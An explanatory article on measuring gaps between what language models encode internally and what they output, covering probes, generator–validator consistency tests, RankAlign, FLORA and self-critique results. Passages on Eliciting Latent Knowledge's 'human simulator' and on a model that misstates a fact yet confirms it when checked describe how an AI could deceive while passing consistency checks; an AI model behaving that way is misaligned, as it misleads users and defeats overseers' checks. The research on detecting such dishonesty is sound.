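# Measuring divergence between what a language model knows and what it outputs

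## What it means for a language model to know one thing and say another

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When someone asks it a question, they usually see only its answer. Researchers can also ask the model afterwards whether its answer was right, look at how probable it made other answers, examine the numbers it computes internally, or put the same question to an earlier version, from before its developers trained it to act as an assistant. Sometimes one of these methods points to a different answer from the one the model gave. People then write that the model "knows" more than it outputs, or that it lies. These are very different claims, and a disagreement between measurements does not by itself show which is correct.

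### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary cut down to four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The ratio between any two of these probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The logit for "all" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", and e to the power 0.3 is about 1.35, so "all" is about 1.35 times as probable. The margin is the logit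 of one answer token minus the logit of its rival.

A rule then picks one token, a step called decoding, which discards much of the information in the probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the output is the same whether that token had a probability of 0.44 or 0.94. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable token. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The chosen token is added to the text, and the computation runs again.

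Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no training as an assistant. Instruction tuning continues this process on requests paired with good responses. Preference training then uses pairs of responses in which a rater, usually a person, has marked one as better. These later stages produce a tuned model, the kind most people use.

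A language model passes text through a series of layers before it computes logits. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activations or hidden states. The logit of an answer token is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last of these vectors, with fixed weights for that token. The margin between YES and NO is therefore also a weighted sum of the final activations, as Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) explain in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* Many other weighted sums of the same numbers are possible, and one of them may separate true statements from false ones better than the margin does.

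A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a vector of the model's activations and scores how likely an answer is to be correct. The researcher trains it on activations from many question–answer pairs that the researcher has labeled as correct or incorrect, then tests it on pairs that weren't in the training data. If the probe works, it shows that someone can extract this information from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

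### One question, four readings

Suppose someone asks a tuned model for the capital of New Zealand. The capital is Wellington, and Auckland is the largest city. The figures below are invented, and each city's name counts as a single token.

| | Auckland | Wellington | Christchurch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit as the answer | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Probability as the answer | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Reply to "Is this the capital?" | No | No | No |
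| YES-minus-NO margin behind that reply | −2.5 | −0.4 | −3.1 |
| Probe score for "correct" | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

Under greedy decoding, the model always answers "Auckland". But Auckland leads by only 0.3, and sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce "Wellington" about four times in ten.

In a fresh conversation, the model answers "No" when asked whether Auckland is the capital. It also answers "No" for Wellington and Christchurch, so its answer about Auckland is not evidence that it knew the capital all along. The margins between YES and NO do provide some evidence. NO scores 2.5 higher than YES for Auckland, but only 0.4 higher for Wellington. The probe also ranks Wellington first, well ahead of the other cities.

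So the emitted answer and the answer probabilities favour Auckland, the replies on checking favour nobody, and the probe favours Wellington.

Real cases can also give mixed evidence of what a model knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an openly available model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" never came up in 1,000 samples. The researchers also showed the model each candidate answer and measured the probability it gave to the word "True". On that test, "Volvo Buses" tied with the wrong answer "BMW Group" at 0.980. A probe on the model's activations ranked both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all four wrong ones.

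### Ranking against accuracy

That probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was 0.465. A threshold of 0.5 would have rejected every answer, including the correct ones, even though the probe ranked them above all the wrong ones. Accuracy counts how many cases fall on the correct side of a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can greatly lower it. AUROC, the other common measure, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Volvo question has two correct names and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The probe ordered all eight correctly, compared with three for the generation probabilities.

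The distinction matters for claims about hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) 1,200 conclusions to check against their premises, half of them valid. It output YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the YES-minus-NO margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. The margin was positive for every conclusion, so a cut-off at zero could not separate the valid ones from the invalid ones.

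Subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC is an easy mistake to make, and the result has no clear meaning. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) does this after testing Qwen 2.5 7B on clinical cases written by physicians. A probe distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, the model's written output flagged 45.1% of the hazards, and the paper describes the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But the probe's detection rate depends on its threshold, and a strict enough threshold would lower it to 45% as well. A fair comparison would set the threshold so that the probe raises as many false alarms as the model's text does, then count the hazards each one catches.

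*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares the accuracy of a linear probe with the accuracy of the model's own output. Some of its questions concern fictional worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, and the right answer follows from the evidence supplied. In models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered that answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes/no outputs were right on 35 to 53% of items. The comparison is not quite equal, because fitting the probe also sets its decision threshold, while the yes/no output has no similar adjustment. The right answer was "yes" on 47.5% of the items, so a model that always gave the same answer would score either 47.5% or 52.5%. Both figures lie within the reported range, so only scores well below them rule out a constant reply.

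### Why tuning can separate output from knowledge

One general reason to expect gaps between what a model knows and what it says is that preference training learns from choices between visible responses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls such data a proxy signal, which developers need because nobody can specify precisely what people want from a model's output. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the process favours answers that sound fluent, confident and agreeable, and does not directly supervise the model's internal states, which users don't see.

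In the New Zealand example, suppose the activations separate Wellington from Auckland quite well, but the people who rate responses prefer a confident "Auckland". Training can produce that answer by changing how the last layers turn activations into logits, without changing the earlier separation. Training adjusts weights throughout the network, so it may change the internal states too, but it scores those changes only by their effect on the response.

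That makes a gap possible, but it is weaker evidence than it seems about where any particular gap came from. Villuri and colleagues found that the base version of their 0.6-billion-parameter model already answered YES to nearly everything, while the base version of a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family was close to balanced. In this family, at least, the lopsided threshold did not originate in tuning.

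The worry goes back at least to December 2021, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what people intend, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. If those actions include tampering that makes the camera show the diamond safely in place, the predictor must take the tampering into account to forecast the picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is really there.

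People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. A reporter trained on those answers could be a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's information into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two earn identical scores on every training example where the person is right, and the simulator scores higher where the person is wrong, so the scores never favour the honest translator. Their answers differ in the cases that matter, where the camera would fool a person. ARC's announcement of the report described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report was a thought experiment without a trained model, but in the same year *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) noted that existing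 language models sometimes gave worse answers than they knew how to give, and proposed research on models that assert only what they believe.

### What "knows" refers to

Such a proposal needs a test for what a model believes or knows, but none is agreed on. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. They tried several on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a tuned model from Meta, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed the statement, but it also replied that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore does not know the fact under a definition that requires a true belief consistent with everything else the subject believes. It does know the fact under a definition that requires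 a true belief with a justification, because it could also produce a sound step-by-step explanation.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said language models don't know things in practice and 11% said they do; among the computer scientists, 31% said they don't and 34% said they do. The sample is small and dates from 2024, but the answers are hard to read as a consensus.

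Gekhman and colleagues avoid the problem by defining knowledge relative to a scoring method, which is any procedure that uses the model to score candidate answers. Their formal definition of hidden knowledge compares such methods. On this approach, "the model knows that Wellington is the capital" is incomplete, because the model can know this according to the probe but not according to the answer probabilities.

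Other researchers require more than one measurement before attributing a belief to a model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a belief from a model's responses to many prompts rather than equating it with any single reply. It finds that the probabilities models state in words measure these beliefs fairly well, especially in more capable models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for attributing a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use is hard to establish with probes because a probe can read information that plays no part in producing the answer.

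### Candidate causes of a gap

When readings disagree, there are at least five possible explanations, and more than one may apply. The answer may be a plain error, in which case nothing in the model favours the right answer and the reading that pointed to it was noise or an artefact of the test. A decision threshold may be in the wrong place, so that the model ranks answers well but outputs the same word for all of them. The model may fail to map its judgement onto the requested format. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility with instructions that, for example, make "No" stand for "correct". The model may be indifferent to truth, so that its output follows what people are likely to accept and nothing the model holds about the facts affects it, much as with ARC's imagined human simulator. Or the model may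 be lying, that is, stating something it believes is false, which takes considerably more to establish than two readings that disagree.

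## Asking a model to check its own answers

The easiest way to get a second measurement of what a model knows is to ask it whether its own answer was right. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a standard test. It opens with an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, then replied "False" to the statement that 7+8=15.

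The researchers send the model a generator query, which asks for an answer, such as the result of 89541 − 9374. They paste the model's generator response, say 80167, into a validator query, which asks whether the computation is correct. The model answers "True" or "False". Generator–validator consistency is the percentage of cases in which this verdict matches what the generator query requested. Computing it doesn't require an answer key, so the test works on unlabeled questions. But without a key, the test can't show whether the answer or the verdict was wrong when the two are inconsistent.

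### Stopping a constant reply from passing

If every generator query asks for a correct answer, a model can score 100% by replying "correct" to every validator query, regardless of what it generated. Li and colleagues prevent this in two ways.

For some tasks, the generator query asks for a correct answer half the time and an incorrect answer half the time, at random. A case counts as consistent if the verdict is "True" when the query asked for a correct answer, or "False" when it asked for an incorrect one. A model that always replies "True", or always replies "False", therefore scores only about 50%.

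For other tasks, they turn the validator query into a choice between two options and shuffle the order. The model might rewrite a sentence to make it funnier, then choose the funnier of two sentences labeled A and B, one of which is its rewrite. A model that always picks A would again score about 50%.

### Scores from 2023 and since

Li and colleagues ran the test on six tasks in June 2023. The first three tasks in the table use randomised requests, and the other three use shuffled options.

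| Task | The generator writes | The validator decides | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a right or wrong answer to a sum | whether the answer is right | 75.6 | 67.7 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | an equation with one number changed so that it hits, or misses, a target | whether the equation holds | 62.0 | 66.0 | 50.2 |
| Harmful questions | a harmless or harmful reply | whether the reply is harmful | – | – | 51.6 |
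| Prompt prioritization | a text in keeping with an assigned persona | which of two personas wrote it | 52.0 | 79.6 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | a right answer and a misleading one | which of the two is right | 95.3 | 89.6 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | a rewrite in a given style | whether the original or the rewrite has more of that style | 94.3 | 92.6 | 74.6 |
| Average (%) | | | 75.8 | 79.1 | 59.9 |

The GPT averages exclude harmful questions, because those models gave the same stock reply to all of them. GPT-4 has a lower average than GPT-3.5 because of one task, prompt prioritization. Without that task, GPT-4 averages 81.8% and GPT-3.5 averages 79.0%.

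The paper's sample prompt for that task shows how a contradiction can arise without any concealed knowledge. The model is instructed to write as an advocate for gun control and describe the benefits of the Second Amendment. In the sample, the generator fails to follow these instructions and praises the right to bear arms. The validator then reasonably attributes the text to a supporter of the amendment, and the case counts as inconsistent.

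These models are out of date, but newer ones still contradict themselves. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran twelve tests of this kind on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They subtracted the chance rate from each score and divided the result by one minus the chance rate, so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. On that scale, GPT-4's 75.8% from 2023 would be 0.52.

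In one test, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right option, then answers the edited question. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. The samples are small, with standard errors of 0.16 to 0.21, so the scores don't reliably rank the three models. When the models gave an example of a concept and later judged whether it was valid, their average score was 0.89.

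### What plain error predicts

Two imperfect skills will disagree some of the time. Let g be the share of generator queries on which the model produces what the query requested, and v the share of validator queries that it judges correctly. The verdict matches the request when the model succeeds at both. It also matches when the model fails at both, for example by giving a wrong answer when asked for a right one and then accepting it. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

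consistency = gv + (1 − g)(1 − v).

If a model answers correctly with probability g = 0.9 and checks answers correctly with probability v = 0.8, it gets both steps right 72% of the time and both wrong 2% of the time, so its consistency is 74%. This is close to GPT-4's average, and the calculation doesn't assume that the model conceals anything.

The same formula can be written as 0.5 + 2(g − 0.5)(v − 0.5). If the model is only guessing in one role, consistency is 50% however good it is in the other. Swapping g and v doesn't change the score, so you can't tell from the score which role is weaker. You also can't tell a good model from a terrible one, since a model that is right 90% of the time in both roles scores 82%, and so does one that is right 10% of the time in both.

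Independence is a strong assumption, because a question that is hard to answer is often hard to check. Without this assumption, consistency can lie anywhere between |g + v − 1| and 1 − |g − v|. For g = 0.9 and v = 0.8, the range is 70% to 90%.

Li and colleagues report enough figures for a rough check. In plan arithmetic, when Alpaca-30B could write out its working, it hit the target on 44.1% of attempts and judged 97.0% of equations correctly. Half the queries ask for an equation that misses the target, which is easy. If the model got all of those right, g is about 0.72 and the formula gives a consistency of 70.7%. The measured consistency was 71.2%, so ordinary arithmetic errors would account for nearly all of the disagreement.

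On trivia, however, measured consistency was 79.9%, much higher than the 55.0% the formula gives. The model answered 66.3% of questions correctly and picked the right option 65.4% of the time. The formula is only approximate here because the model supplies both options and sometimes neither is right, but a gap that large suggests that the model tends to succeed and fail on the same questions, whether it is answering or choosing.

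Random sampling also adds some disagreement. Mancoridis and Hitzig re-ran 200 of their cases five times each with identical prompts. On average, 92.3% of the runs for a case gave its most common result, so a small part of any measured inconsistency would change on a second try.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the contradictions, with a method they call consistency fine-tuning. They collect generator and validator responses from the model, throw away the pairs that disagree, and train the model to make the remaining responses more probable. Then they use the trained model to collect a new set of pairs and train the original model again on those.

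Alpaca-30B's consistency started at 65.1% on the six tasks, higher than in the table because the model could now write out its working in the two arithmetic tasks. It rose to 85.9% after one round, 93.0% after two and 94.1% after three. A control model trained on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, scored 63.4%. The improvement carried over to questions from a different source, where consistency rose from 71.4% to 86.1%.

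The answers also improved in some tasks. In prompt prioritization, the share of responses that fitted the persona rose from 41.8% to 83.7%. Li and colleagues' explanation is that answers both roles agree on are more likely to be right, so the filter selects better training data.

In trivia, accuracy hardly changed, rising from 66.3% to 67.5%, while consistency rose from 79.9% to 96.4%. After training, the model was wrong on 32.5% of questions but disagreed with itself on only 3.6%, so on at least 28.9% of questions it gave a wrong answer and then endorsed it. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the scoring required an exact match and would mark some differently worded right answers as wrong. In plan arithmetic, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 47.5% between the first and third rounds, while consistency rose from 82.4% to 97.0%.

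### Comparing scores for every candidate answer

A yes/no verdict on the answer a model gave leaves out the other answers it might have given. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the small model Gemma-2-2B. The model's most probable continuation of a sentence about what kind of thing olives are was "fruit", but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

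They measure the correlation between generator and validator scores across a set of candidate answers, including improbable ones, instead of agreement on single answers. The generator score for an answer is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first token. The validator score is log(P("Yes")/P("No")). When "Yes" and "No" are each a single token, this equals the YES-minus-NO margin from the New Zealand example.

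In that example, the generation probabilities become log-odds of 0.20 for Auckland, −0.36 for Wellington and −3.18 for Christchurch. The validator margins were −2.5, −0.4 and −3.1. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a rising straight line. Li's test would record only that the model answered "Auckland" and then rejected it, while the correlation also reflects that both roles put Christchurch last. The validator's general lean towards "No" does not affect the correlation, because adding the same amount to every margin does not change it.

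A high correlation can overstate how closely a model's answers agree with its checks of them. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.764 on a task about which categories things belong to, but much of that came from the model separating true pairs, such as bee and insect, from false ones in both roles. The correlation was 0.548 among true pairs alone and 0.451 among false pairs. On trivia questions, where the data contained only right answers, it was 0.194.

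RankAlign also introduces a training method of the same name, which trains the validator to match the generator's ranking. The method takes two question–answer pairs with clearly different generator scores and computes d, the log-probability of "Yes" for the pair the generator favours minus that for the other pair. In its simplest form, the training loss is log(1 + e^−d). The loss is 0.13 when d = 2 and 2.13 when d = −2, so training mostly corrects cases where the validator's ranking disagrees with the generator's.

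The method raised correlations by 0.318 on average. On the category task, Gemma-2-2B's correlation rose from 0.764 to 0.942, with little effect on accuracy. Elsewhere, the two roles agreed more closely but the answers got much worse. On trivia, the correlation rose from 0.194 to 0.568, but the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer fell from 0.528 to 0.096. This measure is 1 when the right answer always comes first among the generator's options.

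### Questions with several right answers

Even a perfectly consistent model's raw generator and validator scores would not match on some questions. For example, a request to name a noble gas has seven correct answers. A validator should give each a probability near 1 of being correct, but the generator's probabilities must add up to 1 across all possible replies. If it treats the seven equally, none can get more than about 0.14. In practice it will favour the familiar ones. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that the same thing happens with synonyms. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct, but people say the first far more often.

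Their method, FLORA, starts from an idealised agent that is unsure which answers are right but never contradicts itself. Let V be the probability that the agent gives to some answer being right. When asked for a right answer, the agent names only answers that it takes to be right. It therefore gives this one with probability G = V × a, where a is the chance that it picks the answer when it takes it to be right. When asked for a wrong answer, it gives the same one with probability W = (1 − V) × b, where b is the chance that it picks the answer when it takes it to be wrong. Dividing one equation by the other gives

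V/(1 − V) = (G/W) × (b/a).

If a common word is equally likely in both cases, a and b are equal and cancel. The validator's log-odds should then equal log G − log W. Subtracting log W removes the part of the generator's score that comes from how common the answer is.

As an invented example, suppose the agent is 95% sure that helium is a noble gas and 95% sure that oganesson is. Whether the request is for a right answer or a wrong one, it names helium 40% of the time when helium qualifies, and oganesson 1% of the time when oganesson qualifies. Then G is 0.38 for helium and 0.0095 for oganesson, a 40-fold difference even though the agent is equally confident about both. W is 0.02 for helium and 0.0005 for oganesson, so G/W is 19 for both, which equals the odds of 95 to 5.

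One way to estimate W for a real model is to prompt it for an incorrect answer. Another, which takes less compute, is to use the probability the model assigns to the answer text without the question. Neither estimate is exact, and nobody can observe a and b to check that they cancel.

The correction closes part of the gap before any training, so at least some of the apparent disagreement came from comparing quantities that should not match. On prompts with explicit formatting instructions, such as an email with at least ten placeholders, the version that needs less computation raised the average correlation within a prompt from 0.163 to 0.440 in Gemma-2-9B. The generator's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect responses rose from 57.5% to 81.0%. On Python exercises with a larger Gemma model, this version improved the AUROC but lowered the correlation from 0.341 to 0.224, while prompting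 for incorrect answers raised it to 0.385.

FLORA then trains the generator so that its corrected scores rank responses in the validator's order, using correctness labels where they are available. The correlation rose to 0.628 on the instruction prompts, compared with 0.355 for the best alternative, and to 0.763 on the Python exercises, compared with 0.490. The largest gain in AUROC over the next-best method was 7.3 points. However, the instruction results come from only 20 test prompts, and with another model, ordinary fine-tuning on labeled answers had a higher AUROC than FLORA on the Python exercises (94.1% compared with 88.9%). The experiments also don't show that FLORA improves the model's answers under greedy decoding.

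### Which role to change

RankAlign moves the validator towards the generator, while FLORA does the reverse. The 2025 experiments also tested moving the generator towards the validator, which worked less well. The correlation reached 0.871 instead of 0.942 on the category task, and on a word-substitution task it was 0.471, below the untrained model's 0.584. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the generator's probabilities may be better calibrated because they come more directly from pretraining, whereas judging answers depends more on later tuning.

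FLORA's results don't necessarily contradict this. The method corrects for frequency and compares only responses to the same prompt, and Rodriguez and colleagues chose tasks where the validator was the stronger role. The better direction depends on which role is more accurate, and determining that requires labeled answers.

Training either the generator or the validator to match the other makes their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. A validator trained to match the generator will approve a wrong answer because the generator assigns it high probability, and a generator trained to match the validator will pick up the validator's mistakes.

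### From inconsistency to dishonesty

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2021 that researchers build tests to catch inconsistent models, arguing that "inconsistency implies that they did not assert only what they believe". The argument uses roughly the definition in *Truthful AI* (2021), under which a system is honest if it believes every statement it makes. Honesty in this sense differs from truthfulness, which requires the statements to be true.

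ChatGPT stated that 7 + 8 is 15 and also that this is false. If the model has beliefs about the sum, keeps the same ones from one query to the next, and never believes both a statement and its negation, then it believed at most one of these statements.

Even then, the model may not have lied. Someone who guesses "Auckland" with 55% confidence may not quite believe the answer, but they don't believe it is false, which a lie would require. The definition in *Truthful AI* still counts the guess as a lapse in honesty. Some statements in Li's test aren't sincere assertions, because the researchers asked for a wrong answer and the model gave one.

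The assumption that a model can't believe both a statement and its negation is also doubtful. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them further on only rewritten sentences that gave a different cure. The models gave the new cure when asked for one, but tended to confirm both when asked to verify each. The training data didn't include any statement that the old cure was wrong.

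Davidson and colleagues found traces of the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using weekly song charts. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a given chart position if that song had held the position a week earlier or later. Such a model gives contradictory answers without concealing anything, and it may have no single belief to conceal. The simplest form of Li's test would miss the contradiction because the model confirms the answer it gives.

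One could go further and deny that models have the beliefs the argument depends on. The FLORA paper says that language models have no internally consistent belief about the answers to a problem, and lists this as a source of error in its own method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers can't tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true.

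*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) used related questions to establish what models believed, and found that larger models' answers passed its consistency checks more often. When a model gives the same answer under many phrasings but asserts the opposite in one particular setting, this is much better evidence that its output differs from what it knows than a single disagreement between an answer and the model's verdict on it.

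A model's consistency in judging its own answers gives little reassurance that they are correct. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared ten models' consistency scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy on medical exam questions. The evidence from so few models is modest (p = 0.036), and within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. The link also weakened considerably without one test, in which the model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. But consistency and mistakes could go together, because a model that leaves out a safety warning and later approves its own advice is still consistent.

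In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) want developers to train models for self-consistency in general, including consistency between a model's behavior and its descriptions of that behavior. Such training could remove many ordinary errors, but it wouldn't reliably remove deception. A model that misstates a fact whenever a user asks about it, and confirms the misstatement whenever a user asks it to check, would score 100% for consistency on that fact. Li's filter would keep those pairs of answers and checks as training data and discard the pairs in which the check exposed the false answer.

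## When models generate better than they judge, and the reverse

A consistency score can't show whether a model is worse at producing answers or at checking them, so researchers also measure each ability separately, using an answer key or human ratings. Some find that models generate better than they judge, while others find the reverse, and much of the disagreement comes from how they set up the comparison.

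### The generative AI paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, started from the observation that models produce expert-looking work and then make mistakes about it that few people would make. They proposed that models learn to generate more effectively than they learn to understand, whereas people usually have to understand something before they can produce it well. If g measures how well someone generates on a task t, and u measures how well they understand it, the hypothesis is that

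g(human, t) = g(model, t) implies u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where ε is some reasonably large margin. A person who writes answers as well as the model does should understand them much better than the model does.

The claim compares models with people, so it can hold even when models judge better than they generate, as they did in the same paper's image experiments. On DrawBench, a set of image descriptions, the image generator Midjourney produced a matching picture for 62.6% of prompts. The best image-understanding model picked the matching picture out of two 84.5% of the time, and people did so every time. The claim still holds because people judged better than the model, and West and colleagues assume that ordinary people couldn't draw as well as Midjourney. Because the generator and the judge were separate systems, this result can't show what a single model knows.

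### Choosing an answer

The first of the paper's two tests, selective evaluation, gives a model a writing task and then a multiple-choice version of it. West and colleagues ran it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarization, commonsense and logical inference. Crowd workers judged whether the models' written answers were acceptable. For the human baseline, workers rated the datasets' human-written reference answers and took the multiple-choice version themselves.

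On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at generating and lost to them at choosing, and both models did so on 7. The human scores for choosing slightly overstate how well one person would do, because they are based on majority votes of three workers. If each worker were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time. The test also doesn't compare anyone's writing with their own judgement, because the reference answers came from other people.

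A model's accuracy at picking the right answer depends heavily on the wrong options. On XSUM, a news summarization dataset, GPT-4 picked the correct summary 100% of the time when the wrong ones were about something else. Its accuracy fell to 19% when the wrong summaries contained subtle errors, while people's accuracy stayed high. To make these harder options, the researchers swapped up to two names or other entities in the source text and had GPT-4 summarize the altered version. GPT-4 therefore wrote the wrong summaries, while people wrote the correct ones. Crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's style to the human answers, so a similar preference in GPT-4 may explain part of the drop.

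### Answering questions about its own text

In the second test, interrogative evaluation, a model answers questions about text it has generated. For example, it might write an article to fit a given summary, then choose which of several summaries fits its article. West and colleagues used only texts that people had verified as correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still made frequent errors, and people answering questions about the same texts did better. The researchers didn't test people on their own writing, but assumed that people would answer almost perfectly.

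A few of the paper's hand-picked examples are debatable. In one GPT-4 story, three friends decide to build a house "after years of saving money and sketching designs", and one of them, Bob, then sketches it. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 replied that the story mentions it once. The paper marks this as an error on the grounds that Bob had sketched many designs over the years, but the story doesn't say which of the friends drew the earlier ones.

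When the writing task had strict rules, the order often reversed, and GPT-4 was better at telling whether its text obeyed the rules than at obeying them. One rule required a ten-word sentence with particular words in the third, seventh and tenth places.

### Generation, discrimination and critique

A year earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had found a way to put generating and judging on one scale. They trained OpenAI models to summarize what a text says about a topic, to predict whether a summary has flaws, and to write a critique pointing out a flaw. Each model learned all of these tasks together, so a gap between them couldn't come from using a better-informed model for one of them. The researchers then defined three quantities:

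- G, for generation, is the average quality of a single answer sampled from the model.
- D, for discrimination, is the average quality after the model samples N answers and keeps the one it considers least likely to be flawed.
- C, for critique, is the average quality after the model samples N answers and writes a critique of each, and a person judges how valid and severe the critiques are. The answer with the least damaging critique wins.

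The main results use N = 2. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. Two independent samples are both right 36% of the time, both wrong 16% of the time, and split 48% of the time. Judgement only matters for the split pairs. A model that picks the right answer from three-quarters of them reaches 36% + 36% = 72%, so D is 12 points above G. In general, if p is the chance of a right answer and a is the chance of choosing correctly from a split pair,

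D − G = 2p(1 − p)(a − 0.5).

A model that chooses among its answers at random gains nothing, however good they are. The gain is also small when nearly all the answers are right. At p = 0.95, even perfect judgement adds only 4.75 points.

If D is above G, the model can tell better answers from worse ones but didn't use that ability to avoid producing the worse ones, which suggests unused knowledge. If D is above C, the model detects flawed answers more reliably than its critiques can show a person the flaws, which suggests knowledge that it doesn't put into words.

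Saunders and colleagues discuss limits to both inferences. Some problems are far easier to check than to solve. A hash function, for example, turns any input into a short scrambled code. Checking that an input gives a certain code is easy, but finding such an input is very hard. A model could have a large gap on that task without holding the answer anywhere. People can tell a cat from a dog without being able to explain how, so a gap between D and C needn't mean that a model is withholding an explanation.

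### Where the expected order failed

Saunders and colleagues expected D to be at least as high as both G and C. D and C exceeded G on every task, except where the models couldn't do the task at all. D also exceeded C on summarization and 3-SAT, a puzzle about making a logical formula true. On summarization, the difference between D and C stayed roughly constant as models got larger, so the larger models were no closer to explaining all the flaws they could detect.

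C was higher than D on three other tasks: adding six-digit numbers, answering reading questions from a dataset called RACE, and putting words in alphabetical order. The researchers suspect this is because of how they measured C. When a model writes that a certain digit in a sum should be 4, a program checks the claim and ignores it if it is false. The model can therefore try a criticism it has little confidence in, and the checker supplies the missing knowledge. D, by contrast, depends only on the model's own judgement. The researchers proposed replacing the outside check with the model's own estimate of whether a critique is valid, and expected D to be higher again, but they didn't test this on these tasks.

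The summarization results have a different weakness, because they depend on human ratings. In another experiment in the paper, with longer texts, people working alone found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries, while people who could see the model's critiques found flaws in 78%. Unaided ratings therefore miss many flaws, so the measured gaps could be too large or too small.

### Selecting from the model's own samples

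Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, measured almost the same difference, D minus G, in models that had not been specially trained as judges. A model answered each question several times. The researchers scored one answer picked at random, then asked the model to choose the best answer and scored its choice. They tested Llama, GPT and other models on maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. Only 2 of 56 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain from choosing. Both were on trivia, where Llama-2-70B rose from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5 from 67.1% to 69.2%.

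Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing than at generating. But this claim was their null hypothesis, and failing to reject it doesn't show that it's true. The strongest models gained slightly from choosing on nearly every task. GPT-4-turbo rose from 93.6% to 94.3% on school maths problems, where perfect choices could have added at most 6.4 points.

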